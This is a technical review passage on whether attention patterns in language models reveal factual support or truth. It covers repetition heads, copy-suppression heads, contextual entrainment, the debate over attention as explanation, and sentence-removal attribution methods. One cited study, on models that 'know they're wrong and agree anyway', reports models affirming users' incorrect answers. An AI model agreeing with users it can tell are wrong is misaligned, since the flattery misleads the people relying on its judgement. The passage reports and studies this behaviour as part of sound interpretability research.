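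Maiorca and colleagues trace the agreement on words to similar predictions. They prove that if two sufficiently smooth models give similar next-token scores, even after small changes to any input token, each input token has a similar influence on both models' outputs. The proof also assumes that influence fades with distance and that each prediction depends on the preceding token. It covers influence rather than attention, but in Qwen2.5-0.5B the two had an average correlation of 0.635 across 85 documents. Among models with the same tokenizer, pairs with more similar predictions also had more similar attention.

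Two models can agree on a false sentence, such as "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1923", because both are trained to predict text. They learn to make similar predictions about what follows the sentence, and the same words in it influence those predictions. Two models that have learned the same misconception could agree especially closely. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Maiorca and colleagues compared true sentences with false ones, so their results can't show whether truth affects agreement.

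Other measures give similar results. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) reports that an image classifier could often match attention maps from different models to the text that produced them, with over 90% accuracy in several settings. *IAM* (2025) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.954 between models of different sizes in the same series, but only 0.568 between series. A shared sink alone can produce a cosine as high as 0.954, so that figure is weaker evidence of similar attention than it appears.

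### Heads that detect repeated words

Balogh (2026), in *The Anxiety of Influence*, looked for heads that attend to an earlier copy of the current word. The main experiment used 100 sentence triplets. In the first version of each sentence, a word such as "doctor" appears twice. In the second, no content word repeats, and in the third, a synonym such as "physician" replaces the second "doctor". Balogh measured three things for each head:

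- **Selectivity** is the average attention from a repeated word to its first occurrence, divided by the average attention from a non-repeated word to a random earlier position.
- **Miss rate** is the share of repeated words that give their first occurrence less than 0.01 of their attention.
- **False-positive ratio** is the average attention from a synonym to the original word, divided by the average attention from an exact repeat.

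Four of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small stood out. Numbering starts at 0, so layer 0 is the first layer:

| Head | Attention to exact repeat | Selectivity | Miss rate | False-positive ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, head 1 | 0.478 | 146 | 0% | 0.08 |
| Layer 0, head 5 | 0.452 | 74 | 0% | 0.01 |
| Layer 1, head 11 | 0.478 | 53 | 0% | 0.29 |
| Layer 3, head 0 | 0.277 | 51 | 0.4% | 0.25 |

Head 5 in layer 0 gave a synonym about as little attention as an unrelated word, so it responds to wording rather than meaning. Head 11 in layer 1 gave synonyms 0.14 of its attention, well above its baseline of 0.009.

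Balogh reclassified the layer 3 head after controlling for text length. The first test measured how often heads respond to new words as the text contains more distinct words, but the text also got longer. With the length fixed at 200 tokens, the layer 3 head put more than 0.1 of its attention on the preceding text for every new word, as ordinary heads did. Balogh concluded that the earlier trend came from length and that the head attends broadly to preceding text. That doesn't fully explain its selectivity of 51, since a head that attended equally to all earlier words would have a selectivity near 1.

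The four heads also responded to repetition in 761 Wikipedia passages, where their selectivity ranged from 15 to 54. Similar heads appeared in two larger GPT-2 models and in Pythia-160M, mostly in early layers. All these models have fewer than a billion parameters, so the exact numbers may not apply to current models. Replacing each head's output with its average hurt predictions for both repeated and new words, so detecting repetition isn't the heads' only function.

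Older studies had already found attention heads that respond to repetition. Vig and Belinkov found a GPT-2 head that attends to words in repeated phrases, with an average distance of 14.2 tokens and an entropy of only 0.41. The low entropy reflects attention concentrated on matching words rather than on evidence. Kovaleva and colleagues found two BERT heads that gave high weight to words shared by two input sentences. Models fine-tuned to judge whether one text follows from another relied on these heads, probably because word overlap is a useful shortcut for that task. Halevi, Tzach and colleagues (2025), in *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention*, found a BERT head whose output vectors link identical tokens across the whole input, so the effect isn't limited to attention weights.

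For grounding, the trouble is that a wrong answer can share more words with a passage than a right one. Take the passage "The bridge opened in 1932 and the tunnel in 1923":

| Answer | Supported | Words that also appear in the passage |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1932 | yes | all |
| The bridge opened in 1923 | no | all |
| The crossing dates from the early thirties | yes | only "the" |

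When a model reads "1923" in the second answer, a repetition head attends to the tunnel's year in the passage. It would attend just as strongly if the passage said that the bridge did *not* open in 1923. Detectors that add up attention to the passage, such as AggTruth, would count this attention as a sign of support, even though the same head would attend little to the passage when the model reads the supported paraphrase. A trained detector can give such heads less weight, but only if its training data contains unsupported answers that reuse the passage's words.

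Balogh found that attention from these heads declines gradually as the vectors representing two words become less similar. If a model represents different years by similar vectors, a head could connect "1923" to "1932" even when "1923" doesn't appear in the passage.

Balogh proposes using the heads to detect hallucinations by flagging strong attention to a word that doesn't match the current one, but does not test this. The method would miss the second answer above, because every word in it is a match.

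### Baselines for surface structure

To attribute an attention pattern to factual support, researchers need to compare it with the patterns for passages that keep the surface structure but remove the support. All the passages should have the same number of tokens, counted with the model's own tokenizer. Matching words should also be equally far from the answer, because otherwise positional heads could produce a difference.

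**Shuffled passages** contain the same tokens in random order, so they no longer state the original facts. If a detector's score for an answer hardly changes after shuffling, the score doesn't depend on what the passage states. A large change is harder to interpret, because shuffling also destroys grammar and makes the text unpredictable. Shuffling whole sentences avoids this problem but can leave the relevant fact intact, in which case it tests only the effect of the fact's position.

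**Unrelated passages with matching words** are ordinary prose, so they avoid broken grammar. For the answer "The bridge opened in 1932", one such passage could be "A museum near the bridge opened in 1871 and owns a poster from 1932." The passage should repeat the answer's words as often as the original does. A third passage of the same length, also unrelated but without the answer's content words, shows how much attention any text of that length receives.

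Suppose a head puts 0.30 of its attention on the supporting passage, 0.28 on an unrelated passage with matching words, and 0.12 on an unrelated passage without them. Word matching then accounts for 0.16 of the 0.18 difference between the first and last passages, and support accounts for at most 0.02.

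## Changing the facts while keeping the wording

Baseline passages show how much attention comes from matching words. A more direct test uses a matched pair, two texts that share the same words and differ only in what they assert. If a head's attention depends on whether a passage supports a statement, it should change when only the support changes. If it stays the same, we can't use that attention to tell whether the statement has support.

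### A two-by-two design

Suppose a model reads a passage and then the statement "The bridge opened in 1932". The passage can use the statement's words or different ones, and it can support the statement or not:

| | Supports the statement | Doesn't support it |
|---|---|---|
| **Same wording** | The bridge opened in 1932 and the tunnel in 1923. | The tunnel opened in 1932 and the bridge in 1923. |
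| **Different wording** | The crossing dates from nineteen thirty-two and the underpass from nineteen twenty-three. | The underpass dates from nineteen thirty-two and the crossing from nineteen twenty-three. |

Within each row, the passages contain the same words, and only the two structures swap places. The statement never changes either, so length, vocabulary, grammar and the position of the year can't explain a difference between the columns. The rows differ in length, so the shorter passages need neutral words to bring all four to the same number of tokens.

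One could then measure how much attention a head gives the first year in the passage when the model reads "1932" in the statement. These invented values show what different heads might do:

| What the head responds to | Same wording, supported | Same wording, unsupported | Different wording, supported | Different wording, unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
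| Wording | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Both, independently | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Support, but only if the words match | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Neither | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The fourth head is the easiest to misread. It would do well on a benchmark where supported answers copy the passage, but fail on every paraphrase. Averaging both rows would give it a support effect of 0.10 and hide its failure on paraphrases.

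Moving any word can change attention a little, so the design also needs an edit that leaves the support intact, such as swapping "old" and "new" in "The old bridge opened in 1932 and the new tunnel in 1923". If the Jensen-Shannon divergence is as large after that swap as after swapping "bridge" and "tunnel", the change in attention is not due to a change in support.

Real facts cause another problem. If the model learned in training that the bridge opened in 1932, the passage that doesn't support the statement also contradicts what it learned, and that contradiction could change attention. Using invented bridges avoids this. Another solution is to use real bridges but make half of the supported statements false.

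In *Text and Patterns*, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) used an earlier form of the method, changing one component of a prompt at a time. When they replaced the numbers in worked arithmetic examples with Greek letters, Google's PaLM-62B solved 25.7% of new problems, compared with 27.4% before. They plotted attention for one randomly chosen question. The average attention per token was almost identical with numbers and with letters, and it was highest near the final question. Attention can therefore stay nearly the same after a large change in the symbols, although an averaged plot of one question can't show what individual heads did.

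None of the experiments below measures attention in all four cells, but each tests part of the design.

### Opposite effects from attention to the same word

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They built 10,000 such prompts from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs true statements with false versions, and kept only facts that the model completes correctly when no false statement comes first. In this example, the prompt supports the false answer, "Google", rather than the true one, "Apple". GPT-2 preferred the false answer in 96% of cases.

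To find the heads responsible, they converted each head's output at the last position into logits, the scores a softmax turns into next-token probabilities. They then subtracted the true answer's logit from the false answer's. Several heads in layers 9 and 10 (counting from 0) strongly favoured the false answer. Two heads, one in layer 10 and one in layer 11, accounted for about 70% of all the contributions favouring the true answer.

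All of these heads attended mainly to the same token, the false attribute "Google". The heads that favour the false answer copy that word. The two that favour the true answer lower the logit of "Google" instead of raising the logit of "Apple", which in these two heads was below the average for their layers. Ortu and colleagues found that both kinds of head also focus on the attribute in Pythia-6.9B.

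These heads have very similar attention patterns but opposite effects. Neither JSD nor cosine similarity can distinguish them, because the difference arises after the heads assign their attention.

The experiment compares heads within one prompt, and every prompt contains a falsehood, so it does not show whether the two heads that favour the true answer respond to falsehood or would suppress any word in that position.

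### The same heads with a true statement

In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) reproduced most of these results and then replaced the false statement with the true one, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". On the original prompts, multiplying the two heads' attention to the attribute had raised GPT-2's share of true answers from 4% to about 50%. With a true statement, the same change lowered that share, to below 90% when they multiplied by 5 and below 70% when they multiplied by 10.

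So the two heads suppress copying in general. They had seemed to favour true answers because the word available for copying was always false. A detector that treats activity in these heads as a sign of truth could therefore be wrong. That activity would correlate with true answers on a benchmark whose source texts are wrong, and with errors on one whose source texts are right.

Campregher and colleagues also found that 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts contain the correct answer in the subject, such as "Apple" in a question about who makes the Apple Watch. With attention multiplied by 10, GPT-2 gave the true answer to 71% of these prompts but only 23% of the others. For those others, it chose neither the true answer nor the false word 45% of the time. After the heads suppress the false word, the model apparently often copies a different word from the prompt, which would mean that much of the improvement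 doesn't come from recalling a fact. The two groups differed much less for Pythia-6.9B, where only 28.6% of the prompts contain the answer.

They varied the wording too, which tests the other dimension of the two-by-two design, though with answers rather than attention. The first sentence stated the falsehood and the second asked for the completion, each in one of three sentence structures. Without any change to attention, GPT-2 gave the true answer this often:

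| First sentence | Second: "[Subject] was developed by" | Second: "Consider [subject]. It…" | Second: "Many people know [subject]. It…" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 4.1% | 6.0% | 7.5% |
| "Consider [subject]. It…" | 21.9% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| "Many people know [subject]. It…" | 19.3% | 7.6% | 0.1% |

All nine combinations state the same falsehood, but the share of true answers ranges from 0.1% to 21.9%. In every row and column, the share is lowest when the two sentences have the same structure. Campregher and colleagues suggest that a different structure makes it less clear that the model should copy.

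The subject matter also affects individual heads. One head in layer 24 of Pythia-6.9B favours the false answer when the answers are places and the true answer when they are languages. Its average effect across the dataset is close to zero, so an analysis of averages would have discarded it. Because the head does not consistently favour true or false answers, it cannot serve as a general signal.

### Words that gain probability by appearing in the prompt

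A model can become more likely to answer with a word that appears in its prompt, even if the prompt doesn't state an answer, an effect that *Llama See, Llama Do* calls contextual entrainment. The researchers placed a short context before a question such as "Greece is located on the continent of", which the context didn't answer. The context could be a true sentence about the same relation ("Japan is in Asia"), a true sentence about something else, or a single random word such as "Promotion".

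In GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, the word from the context became a more probable answer in every condition, sometimes by a factor of 10 to 100. Its probability usually started between 0.00001 and 0.001, so even a large relative increase didn't necessarily change the answer. On questions about capital cities, distracting sentences raised the average rank of the wrong capital in Llama-3.1-8B's predictions from about 1,757th to 38th, while the right capital stayed first on average.

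The study also compares "Japan is in Asia" with "Japan is in Africa". The two sentences have the same form but differ in truth, and neither gives Greece's location. The false sentence raised the logit of "Africa" more than the true sentence raised the logit of "Asia". The models' predictions are therefore sensitive to something connected with truth.

The effect could occur because the statement is unexpected rather than because it is false. "Africa" is an unexpected word after "Japan is in", and a true but obscure statement might have the same effect. Comparing false statements with true ones to which the model assigns equally low probability would separate the two explanations. The experiment measured outputs and the effects of switching heads off, rather than attention weights, so it doesn't show whether any head attended more to "Africa" than to "Asia".

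Because of entrainment, a model that confuses the bridge with the tunnel is more likely to write "1923" if the passage contains that year. Repetition heads also attend to the year in the passage, so its presence there can both help cause the error and make the error look grounded to a detector.

### The same attention for right and wrong opinions

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) used prompts in which a user gave a right or wrong answer to a TriviaQA question and asked "Am I correct?" For each attention head, Pandey measured how much the average output at the last token differed between right and wrong answers, then did the same for statements that the model had to judge true or false. In Gemma-2-2B-IT, which has 208 heads, 13 heads were among the top 15 on both tasks, compared with about one expected by chance.

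The top shared heads attended to the same punctuation, special tokens and template words such as "Am" and "correct" whether the user was right or wrong. Pandey reports no substantial difference in the heads' attention patterns and concludes that the value vectors at those positions already contain the information about correctness.

A short calculation shows how this is possible. Let aⱼ and vⱼ be the weight and value vector of token j when the user is wrong, and bⱼ and uⱼ the same quantities when the user is right. The difference between the head's two outputs is

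Σ aⱼvⱼ − Σ bⱼuⱼ = Σ aⱼ(vⱼ − uⱼ) + Σ (aⱼ − bⱼ)uⱼ

The first term on the right comes from the value vectors and the second from the attention weights. If the weights are identical, the second term and the JSD are both zero, but the outputs can still be opposites. Suppose a head puts 0.7 of its attention on "correct" in both prompts, and the remaining tokens contribute nothing. If the value vector of "correct" is (1, 0) after a right opinion and (−1, 0) after a wrong one, the outputs are (0.7, 0) and (−0.7, 0).

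The same word can have different value vectors because it comes after the user's answer, so earlier layers may already have moved information about the question and the answer into its hidden state when these heads read it. The earlier layers may not need a special attention pattern for this either, since even a head that always attends to the previous few tokens passes along whatever those tokens contain.

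This result fits the "neither" row of the design's table, with two reservations. First, Pandey gives no figures for how similar the attention patterns were, and a small shift towards a token with a long value vector can change the output a great deal. Reporting the size of both terms in the equation would settle this. Second, the right and wrong answers were different words, so the pair did not have identical vocabulary. The prompts contained no passage, so the finding concerns whether answers were correct rather than whether a passage supported them.

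If the value vectors hold the difference, an entropy or agreement measure computed on these heads would not detect it, but a probe on the heads' outputs could. This may partly explain why hidden-state probes often match or beat attention-based detectors on the data they were trained on.

### More attention to a false claim when the answer is wrong

In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) found that attention differed between right and wrong answers. They gave ten open-weight models questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", with the options yes, no and undeterminable. The correct answer is yes whether or not X is true, but the models often answered no when X was false.

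For each question with a false claim, Nguyen and Salim measured how much attention the last token of the prompt gave to the two copies of X, averaged over all heads and layers. This was before the model began to write. They then used a regression to estimate the difference between wrongly and correctly answered questions at the same claim length:

| Model | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Difference at equal claim length, in percentage points | Number of wrong answers |
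|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 3.8% | 7.1% | 2.88 | 292 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 3.5% | 5.7% | 1.54 | 85 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 5.4% | 7.1% | 1.51 | 289 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 8.5% | 9.8% | 1.22 | 341 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.5% | 2.4% | 0.69 | 25 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.3% | 2.1% | 0.76 | 45 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.3% | 1.8% | 0.46 | 103 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.1% | 1.6% | 0.32 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 2.2% | 0.59 | 202 |
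| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.03 | 318 |

The average was higher for wrong answers in all ten models. The difference was statistically significant in every model except Llama 3.2 3B, with or without the control for length. In the other nine, most of the raw difference remained after the control, and in most of them longer claims explain only a small part of it. Few studies of attention and errors include such a control. But it covers only the number of tokens, and the claims that caused errors could also have been more obviously false or about more familiar subjects.

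Nguyen and Salim attribute most errors to models checking whether a claim is true instead of answering the question. They used a judge model to classify the written reasoning. On false claims, responses that checked the facts were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest. Telling the models that their job was not fact-checking raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%, averaged over four verbs such as "believe" and "think".

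The extra attention may therefore show that a model is about to evaluate the claim. It doesn't show that attention responds to falsehood, because every claim in the comparison was false. Testing that would require comparing true and false claims with the same wording and length. Measuring attention to one claim under two instructions, one requiring fact-checking and one forbidding it, would test whether the task explains the extra attention.

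The result is a problem for detectors that treat attention to supplied text as a sign of grounding. The user's sentence supports the answer "yes", but the models attended more to the claim X inside it when they gave an unsupported answer. This may be partly because the evidence that the user believes X is the phrase "I believe that", and the measurement doesn't count attention to those words. A detector that sums attention over a whole passage has the same problem whenever only a few of the words bear on the answer.

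### When attention to the question predicts correct answers

*Attention Satisfies* (Yuksekgonul et al., 2023) provides the best evidence that attention is connected to factual accuracy. It treats a question as a set of constraints that the answer must satisfy. In "Which bridge in Sydney opened in 1932?", for example, the constraints are the place and the year. The paper found that attention to the constraint tokens predicts factual errors, and that answers tend to be more accurate when this attention is higher.

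This is attention to the words that determine the correct answer, unlike attention to the start marker or punctuation. It also suggests a plausible mechanism. If a model has to retrieve what it learned about Sydney, its later layers need information from the position where the name appears, and a head that gives that position little weight will pass on little of that information.

The finding, though, concerns whether an answer is correct, not whether a passage supports it. The constraint tokens are part of the question, so they can't confirm that an answer is right. A question about a bridge in Sydney contains the same constraint tokens whether the model replies with the right name or an invented one.

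Familiarity could produce the same correlation. Well-known names appear more often in training data, so a model has more opportunity to learn both the facts about them and hidden states that later heads attend to strongly. Attention to familiar names would then be high, and the model's answers about them would usually be right. Popularity, meaning how often people write about something, is only one cause of familiarity. A model can also learn a lot about an obscure bridge from a few detailed documents, or be familiar with a famous one without having learned its opening year.

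Van Dijk's prompt-only probe predicted errors before the model had produced an answer, so familiarity with the subject is a serious possible explanation. A signal based on familiarity could still help predict wrong answers, but it would also flag answers about an obscure subject as likely to be wrong even when the model had a passage that answers the question.

The two findings are compatible, even though they point in opposite directions. To name a bridge in Sydney, a model has to use the word "Sydney". It can confirm that a user believes something without evaluating the claim, and evaluating it leads to errors. More attention to a set of tokens can therefore accompany right answers on one task and wrong answers on another, depending on whether the task requires the information in those tokens. A threshold learned on one of these tasks could not simply carry over to the other.

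Two kinds of matched question would help to separate familiarity from support. The first asks a model for several facts about the same subject, only some of which it knows. The name stays the same, so its popularity can't explain a difference in attention between right and wrong answers. The second asks for the opening year of an invented bridge, using one passage that gives the year and another that gives only a tunnel's. No model can have seen the bridge in training, so it is equally unfamiliar in both cases. If attention to the bridge's name or to the year still separated supported from unsupported answers after matching for wording, the signal would have to come from the passage.

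## Whether the attended tokens determine the answer

A head's attention may change with the evidence even if the answer doesn't depend on that head. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's output. Much of the dispute concerns experiments in which researchers change or remove the weights and check whether the output changes.

### Different attention, same prediction

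In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied text classifiers built on an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes words one after another. A single attention layer averages the LSTM's hidden states, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. The tasks included judging film reviews, finding diagnoses in medical notes and answering questions about news articles.

Jain and Wallace kept each trained network fixed and searched, for each text, for attention weights with the highest possible JSD from the original weights, while allowing the output to change by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They often found weights with a JSD close to the maximum of 0.69. For one negative review, the original attention highlighted "waste" and the alternative highlighted "was", but the prediction was 0.01 both times, where 1 is positive. They argue that the two words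 can't both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either one is misleading.

The structure of these classifiers makes such alternatives easy to find. With two classes, the prediction depends only on the attention-weighted average of the hidden states' scores. If the hidden states at "waste" and "was" both have a score of −4.6, which corresponds to a probability of 0.01, all the attention can move from one to the other without changing the prediction. An LSTM makes equal scores more likely because the hidden state at "was" also contains information about the surrounding words.

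Jain and Wallace also compared attention with gradients, which measure how much the prediction responds to small changes in each word. On film reviews, the average rank correlation between the two was 0.37 for the LSTM and about 0.65 for a simpler network whose hidden states each depended on only one word. Notes about patients with diabetes were an exception to their overall findings, because changing the attention did change the prediction. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in those notes identify the diagnosis.

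### Alternatives that a trained model can reach

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that this search bypasses the part of the network that computes attention, so no trained model might ever produce the alternative weights. They trained a second model to match the first one's predictions across a whole dataset while making its attention as different as possible. For each dataset, the table shows the highest F1 they found with an average JSD of at least 0.4:

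| Dataset | F1, normal attention | F1, uniform attention | F1, alternative attention | JSD of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes notes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.409 |
| Anemia notes | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.481 |
| Film reviews, single sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.514 |
| Film reviews, full length | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.405 |

Trained models can therefore have very different attention patterns with little or no loss of accuracy, though the patterns don't always differ as much as the text-by-text search suggested. The uniform-attention column shows that some tasks barely need attention. On two news datasets, uniform weights came within 0.008 of the normal score, and Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded both datasets from the rest of the study.

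Their appendix contains stronger evidence for Jain and Wallace's side. On full-length film reviews, an alternative with a JSD of 0.691, almost complete disagreement, still had an F1 of 0.888, above the score for uniform attention. On the diabetes notes, a JSD of 0.693 reduced F1 to 0.645. Opinions can appear throughout a review, whereas a diagnosis may depend on a few words.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then used the attention weights in a simpler network that processes each word separately. On full-length reviews, F1 was 0.905 with the original weights and 0.700 with weights from an alternative model. The original attention therefore fell on informative words. The alternative model may have worked by moving information into the hidden states of uninformative words. The simpler network can't do this, so high weights on those words would not help it.

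In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder (2020) raise two problems with training such alternatives. A model that has to copy another model's predictions, including its mistakes, will tend to rely on similar patterns and so have similar attention. A high JSD also doesn't show whether the alternative attends to irrelevant words or to different relevant ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that in Jain and Wallace's question-answering examples, the alternative attention fell on another occurrence of the correct word, which still raises the JSD.

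Later results also depend on the task and on what the experiment holds fixed. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that attempts to train alternatives for question answering and sentence inference did not produce different attention. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) reports a high JSD both with newly trained models and with the original model's parameters frozen, but freezing them greatly reduced accuracy. A network apparently has to adapt its hidden states before very different attention works well.

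### Removing attention weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set selected attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and compared the classifier's output before and after. Removing the most attended item usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But in recurrent classifiers that attend to whole sentences, 84% to 90% of texts kept the same predicted class after either removal, even though these models typically attend to ten or fewer sentences.

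They then removed items one by one until the predicted class changed. In every model that mixes information between words before the attention layer, removing items in gradient order took fewer removals than attention order at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. In models without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. So attention weights are a better guide to important words when each hidden state represents only its own word.

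A translation model chooses each word from a large vocabulary, whereas a classifier chooses among a few labels. Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, tested a recurrent German-to-English model. For each English word, they tried shuffling the attention weights, making them uniform and removing the largest one. At least one of these changes left the output the same for 68% of function words, such as "the" and "of", but only 21% of content words. When the model attended only to the most attended position, it still produced 83% of the content words.

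Trying more alternatives could raise these percentages, but the difference between the two groups is still informative. A model can often predict "of" from the words it has already written, but it needs the source text for a name or a date. Attention may therefore be a better guide to the words that matter for grounding than the classifier results suggest.

### What carries over to transformers

Most of this evidence comes from recurrent networks with one or two attention layers. In a transformer, many layers mix information between tokens, and each hidden state passes directly to the next layer without going through the heads. In later layers, attention to the position of "1932" may therefore transfer information about other words. The problem that Serrano and Smith found with mixed hidden states should apply to transformers too.

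Different attention weights can also produce exactly the same head output. In Llama-2-7B, each value vector has 128 entries. At a position with 1,000 visible tokens, a change to the weights preserves the head's output if it meets 129 linear conditions, one for each entry and one to keep the weights summing to 1. At least 871 independent changes meet them. Softmax weights are all positive, so a small enough change never makes one negative. The largest possible JSD between the original and alternative weights depends on the value vectors. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies here too, because the model's queries and keys might never produce the alternative weights.

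Attention sinks complicate the removal test. Serrano and Smith rescaled the remaining weights so that the averaged vector wouldn't shrink in a way that never occurred in the classifier's training. In a transformer head with 0.8 of its attention on the start marker, removing the marker and rescaling would multiply every other weight by 5. The answer might then change a lot, even though the marker contributed almost nothing. Setting the marker's weight to zero without rescaling avoids this.

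Two studies from 2026 found that the amount of attention to a text didn't predict its effect on a language model. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) instructed a model not to use a particular word. When the model's tendency to use it was strongest, the word in the instruction received 1.1% of attention if the model went on to use it and 1.2% if the model avoided it. "Do not" received 0.6% in both cases. These figures are averages over heads, so they could hide differences in a few heads.

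*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five kinds of inserted text. The kind that received the most attention had no effect on the model's behaviour, while the only kind that had an effect received less. Attention followed how surprising the wording was. The comparison covered only 36 matched cases and one layer, so it provides a counterexample but not an estimate of how often this happens.

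### A large weight on a short vector

A large weight on a short value vector can contribute less than a small weight on a long one, as in the 12-token bridge example. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured this effect in trained models. They multiplied each value vector by the head's output matrix, as the model does before adding the result to the hidden state, and then by the attention weight.

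Suppose a head attends to only two tokens, a comma and "1932":

| Token | Weight | Vector | Contribution | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| comma | 0.9 | (0.5, 0) | (0.45, 0) | 0.45 |
| 1932 | 0.1 | (0, 8) | (0, 0.8) | 0.80 |

The comma has nine times the weight, but "1932" contributes almost twice as much.

A long contribution can also have no influence on the answer. If the later layers use only the first entry of the output to predict a year, "1932" has no effect on the prediction despite its larger contribution. Length also doesn't show whether a contribution makes a word more or less likely. The GPT-2 heads that suppress copying attend to the same word as the heads that copy it, and both could make long contributions.

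Kobayashi and colleagues measured these lengths in BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Separator tokens and punctuation had large weights but generally small contributions. For separators, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, so the vectors tended to be short where the weights were large. For tokens other than special tokens, commas and full stops, the correlation was only −0.06.

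Within a head, vector length typically varied by 22% of the average. Attention weights can differ by factors of hundreds, so they may still rank the contributions of ordinary words roughly correctly. Correcting for length matters most for special tokens, punctuation and very common words. Rarer words had longer vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75, while word frequency was almost unrelated to attention weight. In a German-English translation model, weighted lengths also matched words with their translations more accurately than weights alone.

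### When explanation methods disagree

Jain and Wallace treated a low correlation between attention and gradients as evidence that attention does not explain a model well. Other researchers then used higher correlations as evidence that their modified attention explains a model better. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Song of (Dis)agreement* that neither inference is sound, because no established method can serve as the standard.

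They compared attention with five attribution methods, which score how much each input word contributed to a prediction. One of the models was DistilBERT, a small version of BERT. To get a single attention score per word, they used attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all the model's layers.

On DistilBERT, the rank correlation between attention and other methods of scoring each token's importance ranged from 0.05 to 0.27 across five datasets. The other methods often disagreed with each other just as much. On a set of paired questions, the correlation between LIME and DeepLIFT was only 0.003. LIME fits a simple model to predictions on altered versions of the text, while DeepLIFT compares the network's activations with those for a baseline input. Two of the methods correlated more strongly, at 0.39 to 0.60, with the variants built on them.

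Two methods can therefore agree because they do similar calculations. A low correlation doesn't show that attention is wrong, since the other method may be the inaccurate one. Neely and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using rank correlation to evaluate attention. They suggest having people judge whether explanations match human intuition for a particular use, but those judgments wouldn't show whether a model used a passage, because a convincing explanation can still be false.

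### Removing a sentence and comparing the answers

A more direct way to find out whether a model used a sentence is to remove it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, do this for models that answer from retrieved documents. Their method is called ARC-JSD:

1. The model writes an answer with the full text available.
2. The method removes one sentence from the text and computes the model's probabilities for the same answer again.
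3. At each token of the answer, it computes the JSD between the two next-token distributions, then adds up the values.
4. After repeating this for every sentence, it ranks the sentences by their totals.

This JSD compares the model's outputs, not its attention, so it avoids the problems with token positions and attention sinks.

For example, removing "The bridge opened in 1932" might lower the probability of "1932" from 0.9 to 0.2. If all other tokens count as one outcome, the JSD is 0.275. If the model had already learned the date in training and the probability fell only to 0.88, the JSD would be 0.0005.

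Li and colleagues tested four models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on three question-answering datasets. They counted a result as correct if the top-ranked sentence was the one the dataset marks as containing the answer, and they report an average improvement of about 10.7% over competing methods.

ARC-JSD needs one extra pass through the model for each sentence in the text, or about 94 passes on average for MuSiQue. ContextCite, an earlier method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, removes random combinations of sentences in a fixed number of passes and fits a linear model to the results. Its 256-pass version needs 2.7 times as many passes as ARC-JSD on MuSiQue, in line with the reported speedup of up to three times. Its 32-pass version needs fewer passes than ARC-JSD there but is less accurate.

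The accuracy test doesn't quite match ARC-JSD's purpose. Li and colleagues distinguish contributive attribution, which finds the text that caused an answer, from corroborative attribution, which finds text that supports it. ARC-JSD is contributive, but the datasets mark supporting sentences. If a model took its answer from an unmarked sentence and ARC-JSD identified that sentence, the test would count that as an error.

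JSD is also symmetric, so a sentence that raised the probability of "1932" from 0.2 to 0.9 would score the same as one that lowered it from 0.9 to 0.2. If two sentences give the year, removing only one may barely change the model's output, so both could get low scores even though the model relied on them.

Li and colleagues propose flagging an answer as having little evidence when every sentence scores below 0.02 bits. They suggest that such an answer comes from the model's memory or that the retrieved text is irrelevant, but repeated evidence could produce the same scores. Longer answers would also exceed the threshold more easily, because the method adds up JSD over the answer.

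To find the heads responsible, Li and colleagues convert each head's output into next-token probabilities, once with the full text and once without the top-ranked sentence, then rank the heads by the JSD between the two. The highest-ranked heads were mostly in the later layers. Masking the top ten changed the model's output by an average of 2.23, summed over the answer, compared with 1.53 for ten random heads. The random result had a standard deviation of 0.76, larger than the 0.70 difference between the averages, so some random sets probably had just as much effect.

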